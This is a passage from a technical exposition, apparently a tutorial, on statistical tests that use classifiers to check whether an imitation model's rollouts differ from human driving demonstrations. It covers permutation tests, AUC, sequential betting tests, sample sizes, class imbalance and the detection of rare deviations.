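Chen and Lei (2026) derive a Normal approximation for a cross-validated test in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*. The approximation requires the trained classifier to be stable, which roughly means that replacing one observation hardly changes it. Stability is difficult to verify for a large neural network, but the auditor can avoid this requirement by using a single split or a permutation test.

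### Permutation tests

A permutation test replaces the formula with a simulation. If $P = Q$, the labels are arbitrary, and every way of assigning them to the episodes was equally likely. The auditor computes a statistic $T$ from the real labels, shuffles the labels $B$ times, and computes $T_b$ from each shuffle. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is itself one of the equally likely ones.

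With a single split, it is enough to shuffle the held-out labels. The classifier and its predictions can stay fixed because those labels influenced neither, so the test takes very little compute. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) describes a classifier that uses recordings of brain activity to predict which of ten digits a person has in mind. The researchers shuffled 1,000 held-out labels 100,000 times. Median accuracy across the shuffles was 10.0%, as expected with ten balanced classes, and an accuracy of 12.3% was enough for p ≤ 0.01. The classifier's accuracy on the unshuffled labels was 22.6%.

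Shuffling also accounts for fixed class sizes. In the example with 100 flagged episodes, each shuffle keeps 5,000 labels of each kind, so the simulated accuracies have the correct, small spread, and almost no shuffle will reach 5,060 correct answers.

If the labels did influence the classifier, the auditor must retrain it for every shuffle. For example, a network that memorises its training data scores 100% on that data even if $P = Q$. If the auditor measures accuracy on the training data and shuffles the labels without retraining, accuracy drops to about 50% each time, and the test gives very strong evidence of a difference that doesn't exist. If the auditor retrains, the network memorises the shuffled labels too, so every $T_b$ is 100% and the p-value is 1.

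Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov use this argument to show that retraining makes even accuracy on the training data a valid statistic. With the memorising network, however, this statistic gives a p-value of 1 for every imitator, good or bad, so the test can't detect the bad ones. To show the effect of ignoring overfitting, they took data on 1,003 defendants and the judges assigned to them, shuffled the assignments at random, and ran a standard likelihood ratio test, which compares how well a model fits with and without the variables of interest. The false positive rate was between 5% and 7% with 22 coefficients, and between 34% and 37% with 206.

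The retraining has to include every step that used the labels, such as choosing the architecture or deciding when to stop. Cross-validation also requires this retraining, as does the method Hediger and colleagues recommend for random forests, which predicts each observation using only the roughly one third of trees that did not train on it. They found that this method gave substantially more power than splitting the data in half, because every observation contributes to both training and testing. Retraining 999 times is practical for a forest but usually not for a large network trained on full driving episodes, in which case a single split is the realistic choice.

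The auditor must also shuffle labels in a way that matches how the data were collected. If each rollout starts from the same state as a matching demonstration, the auditor should swap labels only within pairs. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov similarly permute labels within blocks when an experiment is blocked.

With $B$ shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$, so 99 shuffles can give 0.01 at best, and the auditor needs at least 999 to reach 0.001. More shuffles don't help if there are few distinct labellings. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), which applies a permutation test to groups of observations, notes that with $M$ possible labellings the minimum is $1/M$. With three groups on each side there are only 20 labellings, so the p-value is never below 0.05, however large the groups are. Accuracy on a few dozen episodes takes few distinct values, so many shuffles will tie with the real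 result, and counting all these ties toward the p-value makes the test conservative. *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) notes that breaking ties at random restores the exact false positive rate.

### What to compute from the scores

Accuracy is easy to interpret and gives a direct lower bound on TV, but it discards most of the information in the scores. A rollout with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. Suppose the classifier gives these scores to eight held-out episodes:

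| Origin | Scores |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.66 |
| Rollouts | 0.62, 0.68, 0.71, 0.75 |

Every score is above 1/2, so the classifier labels all eight examples "imitator" and its accuracy is 50%. But the rollouts tend to score higher. The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this tendency as the probability that a randomly chosen rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen demonstration, with ties counting as half. The rollout scores higher in 15 of 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. Only 2 of the 70 ways to assign four labels of each kind would give an AUC at least this high, so the p-value is 0.029.

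AUC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no cutoff. A test based on it is the same as the rank-sum test of Wilcoxon, Mann and Whitney, a standard test for comparing two samples of single numbers. Chen and Lei cite bounds that place the best possible AUC between $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV}$, with TV on a scale from 0 to 1. An AUC of 0.55 therefore implies that TV is at least 0.05, while an accuracy of 0.55 would imply that it is at least 0.1. This makes AUC better for detecting a difference, although accuracy is better for stating how large the difference must be.

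A third option uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. With balanced training data, a score $s$ implies that the episode is $s/(1-s)$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) averages the logarithm of this ratio over one of the samples. If the scores were the true probabilities, no other test with the same false positive rate would have more power, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. In a simulation with 100 variables and 100 observations per sample, this test had more power than accuracy tests using the same kinds of classifier. Some of the gap may be because the accuracy tests used two-fold cross-validation, which trains on half the data at a time.

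However, neural networks are often overconfident. A single rollout with a score of 0.000001 contributes −13.8 to the sum, enough to cancel 34 rollouts that the classifier correctly scored at 0.6. A permutation test would still control the false positive rate but could have low power. Cai and colleagues' proof that their test is optimal for large samples assumes that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones everywhere, a condition they call somewhat strong and artificial.

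In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) showed that for two Normal distributions with different means, a test based on a linear classifier's held-out accuracy needs only a constant factor more data than the best possible test, even with many variables. This result assumes that the classifier suits the problem and its cutoff is well placed. For most audits, AUC with shuffled held-out labels is about as simple as accuracy and less sensitive to a badly placed cutoff, and the auditor can still report accuracy to show the size of the difference. The auditor has to choose the test statistic before seeing the results, since picking the smallest of several p-values raises the false positive rate.

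### Ranking rollouts among demonstrations

Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Conformal C2ST*, take the idea of ranks further. For each held-out rollout, the auditor draws $m$ held-out demonstrations, scores all $m + 1$ episodes, and computes

$$U = \frac{(\text{number of demonstrations with a lower score}) + \xi}{m+1},$$

where $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1. (If there are ties, $\xi$ also decides the rollout's place among them.) When $P = Q$, the rollout is just one of $m + 1$ interchangeable episodes and is equally likely to take any place in the order. With nine demonstrations, it comes first, second or tenth with probability 1/10 each. The term $\xi$ spreads these places evenly, so $U$ is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. This is true of any classifier that the auditor fixed beforehand, even an untrained one, and at any sample size.

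The auditor repeats this for every rollout, with new demonstrations each time, and checks whether the values of $U$ look uniform. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by comparing $\hat{G}(u)$, the share of values at or below $u$, with the share $u$ expected under uniformity. Its statistic is the largest gap,

$$\max_u \, |\hat{G}(u) - u|.$$

With 1,000 rollouts, a gap above about 0.043 is significant at the 5% level. If 60% of the rollouts rank in the upper half of their group, the gap at $u = 0.5$ is already 0.10.

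Bansal and colleagues demonstrate the advantage with two distributions in the plane. Both are standard Normal distributions, except that the second is shifted by 0.5 along the horizontal axis. The best classifier draws a vertical line at 0.25, halfway between the two centres, and scores each point by its signed distance from the line. They then move the line sideways. The following values come from the Normal distribution, with the third column assuming 1,000 test points from each distribution and the binomial reference:

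| Line moved by | Accuracy | Standard deviations above chance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 8.8 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 56.0% | 5.4 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 51.4% | 1.2 | 0.638 |
| 3 | 50.1% | 0.1 | 0.638 |

Moving the line changes every score by the same amount, so the points keep their order. In their experiment, the ordinary C2ST quickly lost power, while the rank-based test lost none. Some of the ordinary test's loss is avoidable, though. With the line moved by 2, its result is 3.9 standard deviations above chance under the variance formula of Hediger and colleagues, instead of 1.2.

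Rotating the line does more harm. At 90 degrees it is horizontal, and the scores measure only vertical position, which has the same distribution in both samples. The ranks are then uniform even though $P \ne Q$, and the test's power is 0.05, the same as its false positive rate. Ranks can correct for a badly placed cutoff, but not for a classifier that has learned nothing relevant to the difference. If a classifier scores only a car's speed, no statistic computed from its scores will reveal an imitator that differs only in its steering.

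Ranking in this way requires a separate set of demonstrations for every rollout, so with $m = 50$ and 1,000 rollouts, the auditor needs 50,000 demonstrations. Bansal and colleagues had in mind statistical models where samples from the reference distribution take almost no effort to generate, but in an audit of a human imitator, demonstrations are scarcer than rollouts. Because the null hypothesis is symmetric, the auditor can instead rank each demonstration among 50 new rollouts.

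They also offer a variant that needs fewer demonstrations because it reuses one set for all rollouts and tests the average rank. The average rank is equivalent to the AUC, so this is a rank-sum test. Its p-value is approximate, but shuffling the held-out labels would make it exact.

Both variants did well on a task of checking a model's reconstructions of galaxy images distorted by gravity. When the model was moderately biased, the ordinary C2ST detected the bias in 28% of runs, the variant that needs less compute in 50%, and the full version with $m = 50$ in 66%. The authors also tested a fully biased model with a classifier they had weakened by blending its trained parameters with random ones. In the same order, the tests had power of 40%, 74% and 86% when the blend was 80% random, and 6%, 16% and 2% when it was 95% random. Each figure comes from only 50 runs, so small differences are unreliable.

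### Looking at the data more than once

These p-values all assume that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. But an auditor who gets a p-value of 0.08 will be tempted to collect more episodes and test again. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, give the example of a drug trial that finds no significant effect with 100 participants and is repeated a month later with 200. If the drug is useless, fifty such tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, even with new data each time.

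The auditor could divide the significance level by the number of planned looks, for example testing at 0.005 on each of ten occasions. This is valid, but Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, warn that it can make the test extremely weak if there are many looks. They describe Lhéritier and Cazals's alternative for classifiers, which allows any number of looks.

It is easiest to understand as a betting game. The auditor starts with 1 unit of play money. Before each held-out episode, a coin toss decides whether it will be a demonstration or a rollout. The auditor sees the episode but not the label, and divides all the money between "human" and "imitator" in proportion to the classifier's probabilities. The correct side pays double and the other side is lost. If the classifier gave the true label a probability of 0.7, the auditor's money is multiplied by 1.4. Five episodes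 might go as follows:

| Episode | True label | Probability given to the true label | Factor | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitator | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Human | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.68 |
| 3 | Imitator | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 4 | Human | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.15 |
| 5 | Imitator | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.01 |

If $P = Q$, the label is a fair coin toss even after the auditor has seen the episode. With a score of $s$, the expected factor is

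$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(2(1-s)\bigr) = 1,$$

so no classifier can expect to make money. A non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis is called an *e-value*, and large e-values are evidence against the null. The auditor rejects at the 5% level once the money reaches $1/0.05 = 20$. At 3.01 the evidence is still weak, and the auditor can carry on.

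The auditor may check the total after every episode because the game is fair at every step. Suppose the auditor plans to stop on reaching 20 units, or else after some very large number of episodes. This stopping rule doesn't change the expected value of a fair game, so the expected final amount is 1 unit. The probability of reaching 20 therefore can't exceed 1/20, because the expected final amount would then exceed 1. This result, called Ville's inequality, keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% however often the auditor looks. The reciprocal of the money, which is the statistic Li and colleagues describe, is also a valid p-value at any time.

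The classifier can keep learning throughout, as long as each bet comes before its label is revealed. Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, do this in batches. They train on the first batch, bet on the second, add it to the training data, bet on the third, and so on until the product reaches 20. On photographs of faces with positive or negative expressions, their test had less power than fixed-sample tests when data were scarce, but was the first to reach full power. The fixed-sample tests used only one seventh of their data for testing, which probably made the batch test look better by comparison. The batch test needed less data with batches of 16 or 32 than with larger ones, but batches of 8 sometimes made training unstable.

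### How much to bet

The size of the bets affects only the test's power, but the effect is large. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and assigns its answer a probability of 0.6, the auditor's money typically grows by about 2% per episode and reaches 20 after roughly 150 episodes. If the same classifier assigns 0.9 every time, the money shrinks by about 25% per episode, and the auditor goes broke even though the classifier beats chance. Pandeva and colleagues guard against this by blending the classifier's probabilities with the overall share of each label, using the blend that would have worked best on the previous batch. In this example, blending one part of 0.9 with three parts of 0.5 gives the ideal bet of 0.6.

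Xu and colleagues improve how such bets are chosen. At each step of their game, the auditor chooses what fraction of the money to bet on one demonstration and one rollout, and the payoff depends on how differently a learned function scores the two. A common strategy, GRAPA, bets the fraction that would have earned the most so far. But the early payoffs came from a function trained on little data, so they understate how good the current function is.

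Their strategy, FLOE, leaves out each past pair in turn, refits the function to the others, and records the payoff on the omitted pair. It then bets the fraction that would have given the best average growth over these payoffs. The bet still depends only on past data, so the false-positive guarantee still holds. A second version bets more cautiously early on, when the estimates are noisy. Over 1,000 runs on each of four problems, this version matched or beat every competing strategy, and on some problems its power was more than five percentage points higher than GRAPA's.

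These experiments used kernel methods, which compare observations through a fixed similarity measure, so refitting without one pair takes very little computation. A neural network would need retraining for every omitted episode. As an approximation, an auditor could leave out a tenth of the past data at a time, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

Stopping early keeps the test valid, but betting with ten classifiers and reporting only the highest total does not, because the auditor is again picking the best of ten results. Averaging the ten totals is valid because the average of fair games is also fair. One classifier that reaches 200 is enough to bring the average to 20.

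## Sample sizes for detecting common differences

Some imitators differ from people in most of what they do, for example by braking slightly late in nearly every episode. The auditor can estimate in advance how many held-out episodes the test needs to detect such a widespread difference. That number depends mostly on the classifier's advantage and rises steeply as the advantage shrinks.

### From advantage to held-out episodes

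Suppose the classifier's true accuracy on new episodes is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is its advantage, and the auditor tests it on $n$ held-out episodes, counting both classes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for the power of the test:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - z/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} - \epsilon^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Normal variable falls below $x$, and $z$ is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability equal to the significance level ($z = 1.645$ at the 5% level).

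The formula follows from the Normal approximation to accuracy. The auditor rejects when accuracy exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2} + z/(2\sqrt{n})$, and power is the probability that this happens when the advantage is $\epsilon$. Accuracy then has mean $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}/\sqrt{n}$. In the formula, $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ is the signal, $z/2$ comes from the threshold that limits false positives, and the denominator is the standard deviation of a single answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

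For 80% power, the expression in brackets has to equal 0.842. When $\epsilon$ is small, the denominator is almost exactly 1/2, so

$$\epsilon\sqrt{n} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(1.645 + 0.842) = 1.243, \qquad n \approx \frac{1.55}{\epsilon^2}.$$

A power of 95% takes about $2.7/\epsilon^2$ episodes instead. The best possible classifier has an advantage of half the TV distance, which gives these numbers for 80% power:

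| TV | Best possible advantage | Held-out episodes, best classifier | Held-out episodes, half the best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 155 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 62,000 | 247,000 |

Halving the classifier's advantage quadruples the number of episodes needed, so a mediocre classifier requires many more than a good one. At a TV of 0.05, the classifier in the last column needs about 4,950 held-out demonstrations and as many rollouts. If each demonstration lasts ten minutes, the demonstrations take 825 hours of human driving, not counting training data. The formula assumes independent episodes, so the auditor should enter the effective number of demonstrations.

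The auditor doesn't know $\epsilon$ before the audit. They can calculate a value from the smallest TV that would matter and a guess at what fraction of the best advantage the classifier will reach, or estimate $\epsilon$ in a pilot study on separate data.

### Dividing the data between training and testing

The classifier can't learn from the held-out episodes, so a larger test set usually means a worse classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off between the size of the advantage and the size of the test set. Suppose an auditor has 4,000 episodes in total, the TV is 0.1, and a classifier trained on $t$ episodes reaches an advantage of $0.05 \times t/(t + 1{,}000)$. The learning curve is invented, but the powers follow from the formula:

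| Training episodes | Held-out episodes | Accuracy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3,600 | 51.4% | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 52.5% | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 53.8% | 0.77 |
| 3,600 | 400 | 53.9% | 0.47 |

The most accurate classifier gives the weakest test here. Machine learning practitioners often hold out only a tenth of their data, which makes sense when they want a good classifier and need only a rough estimate of its accuracy. An auditor trying to distinguish 53% accuracy from 50% needs a much more precise estimate.

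In a 2020 revision of their paper on classification accuracy, Ilmun Kim, Ramdas and colleagues prove that splitting the data evenly between training and testing is best in one setting. The two samples are equally large, both distributions are Normal and differ only in their means, and the classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates two groups with a flat boundary halfway between their average positions. By their formula, training on 80% of the data takes 25% more episodes in total than an even split to reach the same power, and training on 90% takes 67% more. A neural network that learns nothing useful from its first few thousand episodes would need a larger training share, but half is a reasonable default.

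The choice of classifier involves a similar trade-off. Flexible classifiers can find complicated patterns that simple ones miss, but they need more training data. For example, a simple classifier with an advantage of 0.03 needs about 1,720 held-out episodes, while a flexible one with an advantage of 0.05 needs about 620. The flexible classifier is then worth using if it takes fewer than 1,100 extra training episodes to reach its advantage. Lopez-Paz and Oquab mostly used a network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and saw no significant improvement from more flexible classifiers, but their data were much simpler than whole driving episodes.

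An auditor can also use less training data by starting from a network that has already learned useful features from other data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this when comparing generated images with photographs, but their purpose was to stop the test from relying on checkerboard artefacts. Using a pretrained network is also a risk in an audit, because the classifier can't detect any difference that the pretrained features leave out.

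### What testing through a classifier costs

An auditor who already knows what kind of difference to look for can test for it directly instead of setting aside data to train a classifier. The standard example of a direct test is Hotelling's $T^2$ test, which compares the averages of two samples across many variables at once, accounting for correlations between the variables.

Ramdas and colleagues calculate how much power LDA accuracy loses against the best possible test in the Normal setting described above. Let $n$ be the total number of observations, $d$ the number of variables, and $\rho$ the distance between the two true means, measured in standard deviations. When there are many variables and the difference is small, the best possible power is approximately

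$$\Phi\left(-z + \frac{n\rho^2}{\sqrt{32d}}\right),$$

and the power of the test based on LDA accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-z + \frac{n\rho^2}{\sqrt{32\pi d}}\right).$$

The power of both tests depends on $n\rho^2/\sqrt{d}$, so the required sample size grows at the same rate as the difference shrinks or the number of variables rises. But LDA needs $\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.77$ times as many observations for the same power. Splitting the data in half accounts for a factor of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and reducing each score to right or wrong accounts for the other factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$. Using AUC instead of accuracy would lower the second factor to about 1.02, because replacing Normal scores with their ranks loses very little information.

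Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, derived a much larger penalty, at least $2\pi \approx 6.3$, from the formulas in the 2016 version of the paper whose 2020 revision explicitly gives 1.77. The breakdown above agrees with the revision, so 1.77 is the figure to use.

Small samples can make the penalty worse. Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated 40 observations of 23 Normal variables, with the two groups' means differing by 0, 1/4 or 1/2 of a standard deviation in every variable. They compared several versions of Hotelling's test with the accuracy of two kinds of linear classifier, LDA and support vector machines. Each result came from 1,000 simulated data sets with 300 shuffles of the labels. All the tests had false positive rates below 5%, but the Hotelling tests had more power, most visibly when the means differed by 1/4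 of a standard deviation.

The same pattern appeared in brain scans of about 200 people, who each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. A direct test found 1,232 brain regions whose activity differed between the two kinds of sound, while an accuracy test found 441, 399 of which the direct test also found.

Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- **Discretisation.** Accuracy on 40 observations can take only 41 values. If the answers were independent coin tosses, 26 or more would be right 4.0% of the time and 25 or more 7.7% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would have to settle for 4.0%. Breaking ties at random helped only slightly.
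- **Regularisation.** Classifiers usually include some restraint against overfitting, and Rosenblatt and colleagues argue that testing needs less of it than prediction when the signal is strong. Regularisation can hide a difference that lies along combinations of variables that vary little. In that case, the unregularised tests of both kinds did best, and direct tests had no clear overall lead.
- **Wasted data.** Observations held out for testing do not help to train the classifier.
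- **The kind of difference.** The simulations shifted the means, which is exactly what Hotelling's test looks for.

Discretisation hardly matters with thousands of held-out episodes. The kind of difference matters much more for an audit, because nobody knows in advance that an imitator's flaw will be a shift in the average of some recorded variable. Rosenblatt and colleagues reply that direct tests are just as flexible, since an auditor can compare averages in whatever feature space a classifier would use. That is true, but if the features have to be learned from the two samples, the auditor again has to set aside training data or retrain for every shuffle.

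They also conclude that some direct test always has more power than accuracy. In practice, the auditor has to find that test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared categories of machine learning papers, such as Bayesian inference and deep learning, at the 1% significance level. Their small neural network had a power of 1.00 in all five comparisons, while a standard kernel test ranged from 0.88 to 1.00. On photographs of facial expressions, the kernel test had slightly more power, at 1.00 compared with 0.997 for the network.

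Ramdas and colleagues recommend a tailored test when data are scarce and the researcher can specify the difference, and a flexible classifier when data are abundant and highly structured and the difference is hard to specify. Whole episodes of behaviour usually fit the second case. But an auditor who suspects that the imitator brakes late should also compare braking distances directly, and allow for the extra test when setting the significance level.

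Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy's *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) sounds much more favourable to classifiers. They study how many observations a test needs to guarantee a given error rate for every pair of distributions in a family that are at least a given TV distance apart. For several families, including smooth densities and distributions over a finite list of outcomes, they construct accuracy tests that need at most a constant multiple of the observations required by the best possible test. In some related problems, the gap includes logarithmic factors.

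One simple classifier from Gerber and colleagues works on a finite list of outcomes. It counts how often each outcome occurs in the two training samples and labels an outcome "imitator" if it is more common among the rollouts, breaking ties with a coin toss. The test then checks whether these labels are more accurate than chance on the other half of the data. Reducing each score to a yes or no loses at most a constant factor, which is less than Gerber and colleagues had expected.

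The findings are compatible because a constant factor can be large. A test that needs 1.77 times as much data as the best one is optimal in this sense, and so is one that needs 50 times as much. The worst case for a whole family also includes differences that are hard for any test to detect, whereas Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated one kind of difference that suits Hotelling's test. Gerber and colleagues also designed their classifiers for testing, in some cases to flag only a small set of outcomes, while Rosenblatt and colleagues used standard ones. Testing through a classifier therefore isn't wasteful in principle, but a particular classifier may still waste data on a particular data set.

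### Many rollouts and few demonstrations

A developer can usually generate another thousand rollouts overnight, while another thousand demonstrations require people. With a fixed classifier, $n_0$ held-out demonstrations and $n_1$ held-out rollouts estimate the average of the two classes' accuracies about as precisely as a balanced set of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{4 n_0 n_1}{n_0 + n_1}$$

episodes, if the classifier gives both answers about equally often. As $n_1$ grows, this approaches $4n_0$, which is only twice the $2n_0$ episodes of a balanced set. With 500 held-out demonstrations:

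| Held-out rollouts | Equivalent balanced set | Smallest advantage detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 1,333 | 0.034 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 0.031 |
| 5,000 | 1,818 | 0.029 |
| 50,000 | 1,980 | 0.028 |
| Unlimited | 2,000 | 0.028 |

Four rollouts per demonstration provide 80% of the maximum. Beyond that, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the demonstrations, and more rollouts can't reduce it. The best possible test in the Normal setting has the same limit, because its power depends on the sample sizes through $n_0 n_1/(n_0 + n_1)$.

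Gerber and colleagues find a similar minimum in a related problem, where a scientist has to decide which of two simulators produced some real observations. More simulations can make up for fewer observations, but the scientist always needs at least about $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$ observations, times a factor that depends on the permitted error rate.

Extra rollouts can still be useful in training, provided they don't push the classifier towards always answering "imitator". Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, propose a way to use them. With 100 demonstrations and 9,900 rollouts, it would work like this:

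1. Split each sample in half, giving 50 demonstrations and 4,950 rollouts for training and the same numbers for testing.
2. Divide the training rollouts into 99 blocks of 50, and train one classifier on each block together with the same 50 demonstrations.
3. Test all 99 classifiers on the whole held-out set, using the average of the two classes' error rates, and merge the 99 p-values into one.
4. Swap the training and test halves, repeat the procedure, and combine the two merged p-values.

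The 99 p-values are not independent because the classifiers share their training demonstrations and test data. But the auditor assigns rollouts to blocks at random, so swapping blocks does not change the joint distribution. Zhou and Yu use a fairly strict merging rule that is valid under this symmetry. If all 99 p-values were equal, the merged value would be about eight times as large, so each would have to be about 0.006 to give 0.05. For the last step, they take the smaller of three times the lower p-value and 1.5 times the higher one. Two values of 0.03 therefore give 0.045, as do 0.015 and 0.9.

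Training 198 large networks would take a lot of compute. Zhou and Yu describe a version that needs less. It trains one network on all the training data in each direction, freezes the layers that extract features, and fits only a small linear classifier for each block.

They tested the version that needs less computation on graphs of Bitcoin transactions, comparing 100 graphs labelled suspicious with varying numbers labelled licit. The table gives the power at the 5% level over 1,000 runs. The oversampling method duplicates graphs from the smaller training sample until the classes are balanced.

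| Licit graphs | Ordinary C2ST | Oversampling | Zhou and Yu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.160 | 0.304 | 0.444 |
| 900 | 0.014 | 0.494 | 0.556 |
| 1,900 | 0.035 | 0.615 | 0.767 |
| 4,900 | 0.030 | 0.586 | 0.894 |
| 9,900 | 0.016 | 0.525 | 0.912 |

The larger held-out set explains only a small part of the gain in power from 0.444 to 0.912. Its equivalent balanced size rises only from 160 to 198 graphs, which would raise power from 0.44 to about 0.5 if the classifier stayed the same. Most of the improvement probably comes from training, since the network trains on many more licit graphs and the merged p-value combines 99 classifiers instead of 4. More data from the scarce class still helped a lot, as power was 0.813 with 200 suspicious and only 400 licit graphs, higher than with 100 suspicious and 1,900 licit. In Zhou and Yu's theory, the smallest detectable advantage also depends mainly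 on the size of the smaller held-out sample.

The method's guarantee on false positives holds only for large samples. Its false positive rate stayed below 5% on the Bitcoin data, but was between 6.5% and 7.4% in simulations with 200 variables and samples of 100 and 19,900 observations. The individual p-values rely on a Normal approximation, which is least accurate for the very small values that the merging rule requires. Computing the p-values by shuffling the held-out labels should fix this.

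Zhou and Yu did not compare their method with an AUC test, which needs only one classifier and has no cutoff that class imbalance could distort. An auditor with plenty of rollouts could try this simpler test first by training one classifier with the two classes weighted equally, holding out about four rollouts for every demonstration, and shuffling the held-out labels to compute a p-value for the AUC.

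## Detecting rare deviations

An imitator can behave exactly like people in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and do something no person would do in the remaining one. The sample sizes calculated so far are suited to differences that appear in most episodes. Detecting rare differences requires a different test statistic and often a different way of collecting the data.

### A mixture model

Suppose the imitator's distribution is a mixture,

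$$Q = (1-e)P + eR,$$

where $R$ is the distribution of non-human behaviour and $e$ is the share of rollouts that show it. For any event $A$,

$$Q(A) - P(A) = e\,\bigl(R(A) - P(A)\bigr),$$

so $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = e\,\mathrm{TV}(P,R)$, which is at most $e$. It equals $e$ when humans never do what $R$ does. The examples below use $e = 0.001$ unless they say otherwise.

Particle physicists use the same model to look for new particles, as Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) explain in their review *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*. Here $P$ is the "background" of collisions that known physics predicts, $R$ is the "signal" of something new, and $e$ is the signal strength. Some physicists train a classifier to separate real collisions from simulated background, which is a C2ST, so their experience applies directly to audits.

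The model covers behaviour that the imitator adds to the human repertoire. It doesn't cover omissions, such as never braking for a child who runs into the road, because the term $(1-e)P$ includes everything humans do. To find omissions, the auditor can swap the roles of $P$ and $Q$ and look for demonstrations that no rollout resembles.

An audit detects a rare deviation only if the deviation occurs in the sample, the classifier learns it from the training data, and the test statistic registers it in the held-out data.

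If a deviation occurs in one of every 1,000 rollouts, the probability that none of $n$ rollouts contains it is $0.999^n$, so about 3,000 rollouts give a 95% chance of at least one occurrence. But the deviation must occur in both the training part, so that the classifier can learn it, and the held-out part, so that it can affect the test. With 3,000 rollouts in each part, the chance that both contain at least one example is about 90%, and one example per part is rarely enough for the classifier to learn the deviation or for the test result to reflect it.

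### Why accuracy barely registers a rare deviation

For the third requirement, we assume the classifier has learned to recognise the deviation perfectly. The best possible advantage is then $e/2 = 0.0005$. At that advantage, 80% power requires 6.2 million held-out episodes, according to the power formula for accuracy, which treats each answer as about as noisy as a coin toss.

A real classifier would probably do worse, because it also has to answer on ordinary episodes. The correct score for an ordinary episode is

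$$\frac{1-e}{2-e} = 0.49975,$$

just below the usual cutoff of 1/2. The errors in a trained classifier's scores are far larger than 0.00025, so ordinary episodes land on both sides of the cutoff, and the classifier is in effect guessing. If it guesses on ordinary episodes and recognises every deviation, its accuracy is only 50.025%, since guessing would have been right on half of the deviations anyway. Detecting that advantage takes about 25 million episodes.

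AUC is a good default for common differences but doesn't help much with rare ones. If every deviant rollout outscores every demonstration and the ordinary scores are uninformative, the AUC is 0.5005, and the test needs about 8 million episodes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also weak here. Its statistic estimates a gap that can't exceed 0.001, and chance alone can produce a gap that large until the auditor has about 1.8 million rollouts, even if the human score distribution is known exactly. Amram and colleagues warn that this test is insensitive to the tails and would likely miss outliers.

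### Counting flagged episodes

The auditor can do much better by raising the cutoff until the classifier flags only the deviation. Suppose it flags $k$ held-out rollouts and no demonstrations. If $P = Q$ and the two held-out samples are equally large, each flagged episode was equally likely to come from either sample, so the p-value is about $2^{-k}$. The result is significant at the 5% level with five flagged rollouts (0.031) but not with four (0.063).

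The number of deviations among $n$ held-out rollouts is approximately Poisson with mean $n/1{,}000$. For an 80% chance of seeing at least five deviations, the mean has to be 6.7, so the auditor needs about 6,700 held-out episodes per class, or 13,400 in total. A test based on the guessing classifier's accuracy needs 25 million, roughly 1,800 times as many, even though both classifiers recognise every deviation.

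Extra rollouts can replace some demonstrations. With four held-out rollouts per demonstration, a flagged episode is a rollout with probability 0.8 under the null hypothesis, so the auditor needs 14 flagged rollouts instead of five. This takes about 17,000 rollouts but only 4,250 demonstrations. With unlimited rollouts, the number of demonstrations approaches a minimum of about 3,000, because the auditor still has to show that humans don't do the same thing as often as once in 1,000 episodes. The demonstrations have to be effectively independent, and an odd habit may be confined to a few people.

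A lemma by Gerber and colleagues explains the improvement. Let $S$ be the set of episodes that the classifier flags, and define its *separation* and *size* as

$$\mathrm{sep}(S) = |P(S) - Q(S)|,$$

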